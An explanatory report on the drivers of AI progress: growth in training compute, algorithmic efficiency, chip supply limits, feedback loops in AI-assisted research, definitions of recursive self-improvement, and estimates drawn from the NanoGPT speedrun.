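# Hardware trends, algorithmic progress and the feedback loop in AI research

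## What drives AI progress and how the parts feed each other

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2020, most visibly in language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train each new generation with more computing power than the last. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms, so the same amount of computing power yields a more capable model. Data matters too, though it is hard to separate from the algorithms, because researchers consider choosing better data part of improving a method.

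More recently, AI systems have begun to do some of the research themselves, mostly programming so far. Better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Whether this feedback loop speeds up progress modestly or makes it keep accelerating depends on a few quantities, most of them poorly measured.

### Computing and its uses

People in the field call computing power "compute." They usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

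*Training compute* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the largest known training run is for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There may be larger runs, since public figures for models trained after 2024 are scarce.

*Experimental compute* goes into training models for research, such as small ones that test an idea or larger ones that nobody releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the other 90% went to training that did not directly shape any public product.

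*Inference compute* is the compute used to run a model after training, for example to answer a customer's question or write code for the company's own researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but this figure doesn't show how large that share is. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any company spends on inference for research, and they suspect that it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

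The same chips can often serve all three purposes, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose how to use them. Chip time spent running an AI research assistant can't be used to test the assistant's ideas.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can be scored on how well it predicts the next piece of a text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its score by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure and may not follow the same trend.

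*Effective compute* combines both kinds of progress into one number by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of 4 to 6), and a common but contested estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year. At those rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A company that uses five times as much compute as last year would get a model that last year's methods could have matched only with fifteen times last year's compute. Over three years, compute would grow 125-fold and algorithmic efficiency 27-fold, so effective compute would grow 3,375-fold.

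The gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so a yearly factor of 5 from compute and a factor of 3 from algorithms give a factor of 15. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to say how much of the growth came from each source. In orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, a factor of 5 is 0.70 and a factor of 3 is 0.48, which add up to 1.18. By this measure, compute accounts for about 59% of the yearly growth and algorithms for about 41%.

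Another reason to use a logarithmic scale, and the more important one for judging acceleration, is that it shows a constant growth rate as a straight line. The line bends upwards if the growth rate rises. On an ordinary chart, anything that multiplies by a constant factor each year looks as if it is taking off at whatever date the chart ends.

The multiplication assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale, but some algorithms help only in large training runs. The fifteenfold figure is therefore best read as an accounting convention rather than a law.

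### Capability, and how one thing responds to another

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a common measure of the resulting capabilities, combining scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Individual tests stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so comparing models over several years requires moving from older tests to harder ones. Epoch AI explains that it links the tests by estimating their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them.

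The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 140 is halfway between those two, but calling it 8% better than a model at 130 would be meaningless, because only differences between scores count. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", a measure by the research organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete. In a newer comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

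Scores on the index have risen roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute has added a similar number of points. The next ten points therefore require far more compute than the last ten did, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

The remaining tool is *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. Say a laboratory adds 1% to its experimental compute, changes nothing else, and finds algorithmic improvements 0.5% faster. The elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 over larger changes, the laboratory needs four times the compute to double its rate of discovery, because the square root of four is two. (These numbers are invented; the real ones are in dispute.)

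Elasticities are useful for studying loops because they multiply along a chain. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable on some scale, and 1% more capability makes research 0.3% faster, then 1% more efficiency makes research 0.6% faster. Cunningham and colleagues build their whole analysis on products of this kind. Whether progress can feed on itself depends on how large the products are once every path around the system is included.

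### Three loops

The **software loop** runs on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems write research code, propose ideas, and set up and analyse experiments. Some of those experiments lead to better algorithms. Developers use these to train a more capable model, or to run an equally capable one with less compute, so more copies can run on the same chips. The new systems then work on the next round of research.

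The number of AI copies can grow fast. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from a careers charity, starts from a hypothetical 10 million AI workers. Efficiency gains have let the same chips run about three times as many models each year, so three years' worth of gains would increase the 10 million to 270 million.

This loop requires AI that is good at AI research, enough compute for experiments, and people to do whatever the AI cannot yet do. The AI does not have to be good at law or nursing, so in principle the loop could run with little visible effect on the wider economy. A full turn includes experiments and a training run, so few people still expect the whole process to happen overnight, and months is the more common guess. Some gains come sooner, such as code that makes an existing model run faster, because they need no retraining.

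In the **chip technology loop**, AI helps engineers design better chips or better ways of making them, manufacturers produce those chips, and AI companies train and run the next models on them. The loop needs factories, specialised equipment and physical tests as well as research ability. Each turn takes years because new chips must be made in quantity and installed in data centres before they can contribute to AI progress.

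In the **investment loop**, a more capable model earns more revenue or attracts more investors, and the company uses the money to buy more chips and data and hire more staff, which lets it build a more capable model. This loop does not require AI to do any research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could accelerate progress by itself if each gain in capability brought in enough money, and enough of that money turned into capability.

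Of the three loops, this one's effects are the easiest to see so far. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, while the computing a dollar buys grows by 49%. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to its actual growth. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper chips, although the figures cover slightly different years.

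Revenue has also grown quickly, by 4 to 5 times a year at the frontier companies according to 80,000 Hours and by about 3 times, with some outliers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But investors fund most of the spending. The loop therefore depends partly on how much people expect AI to earn, and it could slow long before it reaches any technical limit if investors change their minds. Raising money can take weeks, but building and filling data centres takes a year or more. 80,000 Hours describes scenarios, unfolding over 5 to 20 years, in which chips and robots do most of the work.

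The loops also reinforce one another. If the software loop stalls for lack of experimental compute, money from the investment loop can buy more compute. Holding the chips fixed isolates one mechanism for analysis, but no AI company operates under that constraint.

### Good's argument and the missing step

The idea of a feedback loop in AI research predates current AI technology. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

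Good was wrong about the date, and his logic also has a problem, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine's redesign adds 10 points of capability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 20 points, so there is no explosion.

Later writers turned the gap into an explicit premise, as *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) recounts. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking power is gained by using existing thinking power to make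 more. Both versions make the conclusion depend on a quantity, which is an improvement because one can try to estimate it.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, which gives some reason to doubt that the feedback loop will speed up AI progress. This evidence isn't conclusive, because better AI, unlike better seeds, helps with further research. The outcome depends on whether that extra help outpaces the growing difficulty of the research.

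### What "recursive self-improvement" means

This feedback loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", a term that now causes a good deal of confusion. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 research papers and found the same vocabulary used for very different goals, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that carries out AI research. Two METR researchers who had helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues wrote a short note about it, in which they sorted the rival meanings used in the debate about the pace of progress.

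Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models as recursive self-improvement. By that definition, it has clearly begun. But the definition is so broad that almost every technology would meet it. Engineers, for example, have used computers to design better computers for decades.

Others, such as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, apply the term only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, so that the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use the term most strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet. Clark has also described a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, alongside the "maximalist"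 one.

AI could take over every research task without speeding up progress for long, if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI's ability to find them. Progress could also accelerate for some time while people still did part of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and speak of *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems keep making progress faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. This report uses their term from here on for feedback strong enough to accelerate progress. A company that speeds up because it doubles its staff every year does not qualify, because its outside inputs are growing. A tool that makes every researcher twice as fast, but only once, does not qualify either, because progress becomes faster but does not keep accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration may still end,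 since the elasticities can fall as easy improvements run out or some other input becomes scarce.

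## How fast computing gets cheaper and more plentiful

A company can increase its training compute by buying faster chips, buying more chips, running them for longer, or using a larger share of their peak speed. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three for leading models released from 2018 on.

| What grew | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
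| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms, like the earlier split between compute and algorithms, and they add up to 101% because of rounding. Multiplying the three factors gives growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the training compute of these models grew about 4.2-fold. The product is lower because Epoch AI knows the chip count for some models and the run length for others. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3-fold a year.

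Chips rarely reach the top speed on their specification sheets, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. *Utilisation* is the share of that speed they reach, so it can't grow past 100%. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Among those, it rose about 1.1-fold a year, but the interval starts at 1.0, which would mean no growth. A 1.1-fold yearly rise would explain only 7% of the growth in training compute.

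The more familiar fivefold figure covers only language models, starting in 2020. If the same shares apply to it, faster chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year, and chip time (the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run) contributes about 3.3.

Faster chips also have higher prices, so spending has to cover those as well as more chip time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the release prices of data-centre chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, have doubled about every five years, or risen 15% a year. Spending would then have to grow about 3.7-fold a year to pay for both, and speed per dollar would grow only about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending would account for about 82% of the fivefold growth. The cost trend in the previous section gave roughly three quarters, but the two calculations use different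 chips and different years, so the gap between them doesn't mean much.

Growth in run length probably has to stop first. A run that takes more than a year ends with a model built on outdated methods and chips, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft upper limit. At 1.53-fold growth a year, a 100-day run becomes a one-year run in about three years. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would drop from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold. Companies could make up the difference by spending more to buy chips faster.

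### What a dollar of hardware buys

*Hardware price-performance* is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars.

That average includes a large jump. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips (mainly the H100) to its Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one such jump are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run rate, with price-performance doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

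The GB200, an early Blackwell chip, delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much. These ratios compare theoretical peak speeds, so a real workload may gain more or less. Nvidia began shipping the next generation, Rubin, in 2026, but according to Epoch AI it had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July, so the sales-based figures end with Blackwell.

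Google's TPU v6e looks much better still, at 5.88 times the H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 is at 4.38 times. Much of that advantage comes from pricing rather than technology. Google and Amazon design these chips themselves and pay manufacturing partners to make them, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. An outside buyer would probably pay more for a TPU than Google does.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, and rents can rise even as the hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly prices for AI chips rose in 2026 and were up about 30% by May. A laboratory without a long contract could therefore pay more for the same computation on the same chip, which the purchase-price figures for 2023 to 2025 don't capture.

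### Why chips improve, and which gains can be repeated

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is 41% a year. AI chips have improved faster. On Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62% a year, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for precise simulations, doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the measure.

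Both kinds of arithmetic benefited from the same shrinking transistors, so something else must explain the difference. Part of the explanation is Nvidia's choice of which customers to serve, since chip area used for one kind of arithmetic isn't available for the other.

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area. Manufacturers have been shrinking transistors for decades and can probably shrink them further, but the features they etch are now approaching the scale of individual atoms, which makes each new reduction harder.

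**Number formats with fewer bits** have given AI chips a gain that most other computing can't use. Halving the bits in a number halves the memory it takes up and simplifies the circuits it needs, which roughly doubles the number of operations per second. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision surprisingly well. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and the three halvings from 32 to 4 increase operations per second about eightfold. According to Epoch AI, there is little or no room left for further reductions; a 2-bit number can take only four values.

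The 49% figure leaves out most of this gain because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations per second with half the bits therefore scores the same. Training compute counts operations regardless of how many bits they use, so its growth could slow as chipmakers run out of narrower formats, even if price-performance on Epoch AI's measure keeps improving at the same rate.

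**Specialised matrix units** are designed to multiply grids of numbers, which is nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. A matrix unit performs a whole block of multiplications and additions for one instruction, while an ordinary processor handles a separate instruction for each small calculation. Handling fewer instructions leaves more of the chip's area and power for arithmetic. Designers can make this switch only once. Adding more or larger units afterwards takes more transistors, so further gains depend mostly on shrinking the transistors again.

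**Memory bandwidth**, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. On Nvidia's chips, memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, 16-bit arithmetic speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about 8-fold. Chips with plenty of arithmetic power can therefore sit idle while they wait for data. Manufacturers can repeat the gain in memory by adding more of it and widening its connections, though memory is already the most expensive part of an AI chip.

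**Links between chips** matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip, and the chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly. Better links let more chips work together without long waits, and engineers can keep improving them. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference hardware that accounts for memory and links as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations alone can evidently miss a lot of progress in hardware, at least for running models.

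### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic so that they can be added up. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes time. The sales figures are based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and for most individual chips the upper end of the interval is about twice the lower end.

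The total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A newer estimate, from October 2026, looks slower, but it measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. That has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

These two figures are compatible, because a stock that has only recently begun to build up grows faster than the sales that add to it. Suppose sales are 1 unit in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third. The stock is then 1, 3.5 and 9.75, so it grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, and its annual growth keeps falling towards 2.5-fold. Unless sales growth speeds up again, the stock's doubling time will lengthen from seven months to nine. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't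 statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin.

Google's chips show no such lull. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful.

The largest single sites have grown even faster than sales. According to Epoch AI, the largest had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Growth was slower before August 2024, with a doubling every nine months according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that even the original Colossus could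 have repeated the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under two hours.

Published plans suggest slower growth from here. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If it becomes the largest site on schedule, the doubling time from Colossus 2 will be nearly eleven months. An unannounced site could still shorten that time.

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip sales, partly because training runs have become longer and partly because the leading companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or roughly fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

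That share can't rise forever. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, their share reaches that level in about three. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's stock.

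### What limits the supply

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that memory and packaging, rather than processors, held back chip production in 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, most of which is made by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry.

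A shortage like this can occur even when supply is growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Demand grew even faster. Manufacturers can't respond quickly because each new factory takes years to complete and can cost tens of billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) points out that they are also cautious about expanding, since they could be left paying for the new factories if demand collapsed.

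**Electric power** limits how many chips a data centre can run. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and servers, networks and cooling roughly double the power needed. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

More efficient chips use less electricity for the same amount of computing, but total demand for electricity still rises with spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity doubled every seven months, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites improved by roughly 40% a year. Across the industry, computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much demand for electricity as before.

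Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI, which is fast for a project of that size. Local opposition can delay or stop a project, for instance when residents fight its permits or power lines. Average build times are a poor guide to how often this happens because they exclude cancelled projects.

**Capital** may be the hardest limit to get around at current growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has cost about $35 billion at a size of 700,000 H100-equivalents. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. However, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's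 expansion, according to a study Epoch AI published in August.

In May, Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the chips, increasing their compute fourfold each year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with chips getting cheaper. After two such years, spending would exceed $4 trillion a year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

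If spending on chips stopped growing, the stock of chips would still expand because companies would keep buying them every year. At the long-run rate of improvement, the same budget would buy about a third more computing than the year before.

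## Measuring algorithms by retraining to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score that an old model reached, train a model to the same score with newer methods, and compare the training compute. The factor by which compute fell is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Repeating this with models from different years gives a rate of progress.

### Reading a gain from two curves

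A method does better with more compute, so researchers can compare two methods by training each at several scales and plotting a curve of performance against compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the horizontal distance between the two curves.

In an invented example, an old method mislabels 30% of test images after 10 units of compute and 22.5% after 100. A new method reaches the same error rates with 2 and 20 units. The old method needs five times as much compute at either error rate, so the gain is 5. The gain at a score *s* is C_old(*s*) / C_new(*s*), where C(*s*) is the compute a method needs to reach that score.

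One could also compare the curves vertically. With 10 units of compute each, the old method has an error rate of 30% and the new one about 24.5%. But it's hard to say whether 5.5 points on an image test is more progress than 2 points on a translation test. Measuring progress in compute gives both tests a common unit.

The invented curves stay the same distance apart, but real curves may diverge or cross, and the gain then depends on which score the researcher picks.

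In many comparisons, researchers follow a single training run and note how much compute it has used when it passes the target, rather than using the full curves. This takes little extra work because, as OpenAI points out, every experiment produces a learning curve anyway.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Using mostly open-source versions of later networks, Hernandez and Brown worked out how much training compute each needed to match that accuracy.

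| Network | Date | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 44-fold |

The compute needed to train an AlexNet-level network halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper over those seven years. The two gains multiply, so training such a network became nearly 500 times cheaper.

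Later networks needed fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per image. One weakness of the comparison is that it depends on how long AlexNet's designers chose to train their network. If they had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. The designers had little reason to limit computation, since they were trying to set a record rather than reach a known score.

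Progress looked faster on other tasks. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched an earlier English-to-French translation system with 61 times less compute three years later. At a higher translation score, the reduction was ninefold in about a year. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 needed five times less compute only three months after the original. That rate would amount to a 625-fold reduction over a year, but it presumably couldn't continue that long. OpenAI describes a pattern in which a new ability first takes a great deal of compute and developers then greatly reduce the amount needed, so a short period just after a breakthrough is a poor guide to the long-run rate of progress.

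Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022) that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. They fitted a statistical model to published results instead of retraining networks. Their 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes the 16-month figure.

Algorithms outside AI have improved unevenly. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered problems such as chess and factoring large numbers, found gains from algorithms about 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) examined 113 families of algorithms. About half had improved little or not at all, while 30 to 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware for moderately large problems.

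### The NanoGPT speedrun

For language models, the best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The score comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) set out the contest's rules and early results.

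The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a loss of 3.28 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27, as a geometric average. Contestants may not change the training text, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that their results weren't due to luck.

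Karpathy's version took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was just under 3 minutes, and these five changes had contributed most:

| Change | Date | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several updates to the architecture | October 2024 | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47-fold |
| Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | June 2024 | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43-fold |
| FlexAttention | November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43-fold |
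| Skip connections and other adjustments | November 2024 | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32-fold |
| Muon optimiser | October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26-fold |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Rotary embeddings encode each token's position. FlexAttention is a software tool that let contestants compare each token with only a limited range of earlier tokens, so the chip had fewer pairs to process. Skip connections carry information from early layers of the network directly to later ones.

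Muon is an optimiser, the part of training that turns the model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. With ordinary optimisers, a few directions tend to dominate each adjustment, and Muon evens them out. Jordan estimates that this makes the model learn about 1.5 times as much from the same text, while adding less than 2% to the training time.

Together these changes made training five times faster, and a series of smaller ones made it another three times faster. Most of the time saved came from needing less text. The record-setting model of early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's.

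The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025. In the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was about 86 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, which makes the total speed-up about 35-fold.

Over those two years, training became 15 times faster in the first eight months and then about 1.9 times faster per year. METR, with help from the AI model Claude, sorted the records by where each idea came from and found that the first 20 mostly applied or adapted techniques from published research, with Muon the only new invention. Of the 31-fold speed-up by March 2026, applying existing techniques contributed a factor of 6.7, adapting them 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. The early rate therefore mostly reflects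 how fast contestants could gather existing improvements, which is much faster than anyone was discovering them.

The contest also allows a rough estimate of the labor cost of progress. METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The effort behind each successful contribution seems to have stayed fairly stable since January 2025, which surprised METR because it had expected improvements to take more work over time. But two interviews and an AI model's estimates of working hours are thin evidence, and the public record leaves out failed attempts.

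### What the 700-fold figure measures

Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for GPT-2, about 2.5-fold a year, measured as a fall in training time. They don't give a source, but the number closely matches an estimate of 707 by their co-author Parker Whitfill. According to METR, Whitfill's figure is the speed-up on fixed hardware, so none of it comes from faster chips.

However, a chip can finish training sooner by doing fewer operations or by doing them faster. Whitfill estimates that efficiency measured by the number of operations grew only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years that comes to a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 of the 700-fold gain for better software and number formats. FlashAttention, for example, is software that reorganises part of the calculation so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. Since algorithmic efficiency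 is defined by the number of operations, 700-fold is far too high an estimate of its gain for GPT-2-level training, and 2.5-fold a year is too fast.

Karpathy's separate estimate also comes to about 2.5-fold a year, but it includes faster hardware. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* reports that training the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that in January 2026 he beat its average score on 22 tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He credits better chips, software, algorithms and data.

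*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of an operation fell about 11-fold between the chips OpenAI used in 2019 and the H100. Dividing 600 by 11 leaves a 55-fold gain from everything else, or about 1.8-fold a year. The hardware estimate is probably too high for this comparison, because it uses the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers. Karpathy's January run used 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles about half as fast. With that correction, hardware accounts for a factor of 5.5 and everything else for about 110, or nearly 2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for between 27% and 37% of the fall in cost.

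| Estimate for GPT-2-level training | What fell | Faster hardware included? | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill | Training time on the same chips | No | 2.5 |
| Karpathy | Cost in dollars | Yes | 2.5 |
| Karpathy, without the hardware gain | Cost in dollars | No | 1.8–2.0 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Operations, with the same data | No | 1.6 |
| The same, with better data and better use of it | Operations | No | 2.2 |

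The estimates disagree most about software. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that running operations more efficiently gave a saving of only about 2.25-fold from 2019 to 2024 and about 1.1-fold during the speedrun, far less than the 17- to 26-fold that Whitfill's numbers imply. The baseline may explain part of the gap. Old code looks very slow on a modern chip if it doesn't use the fast 16-bit circuits. A test on fixed hardware counts the switch to 16 bits as better software, while a comparison of what people paid counts those circuits as better hardware.

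Changes in training data also complicate the measurement. The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, but Karpathy's nanochat project, which produced the $73 model, doesn't. By March 2026, the training time on nanochat's *Leaderboard* had fallen from 3.04 hours to 1.80, which would cost about $43 at the same hourly price. The largest single drop, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came with a new dataset. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, and each had made the results worse.

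### What a fixed score leaves out

With the data, chips and target fixed, a difference in training time can come only from the method or from chance. When Karpathy ran the same nanochat training command seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Researchers can account for this variation by repeating runs, which are cheap at GPT-2's scale. The speedrun also publishes the code for every record, so anyone can check a claimed improvement or test it in a different model.

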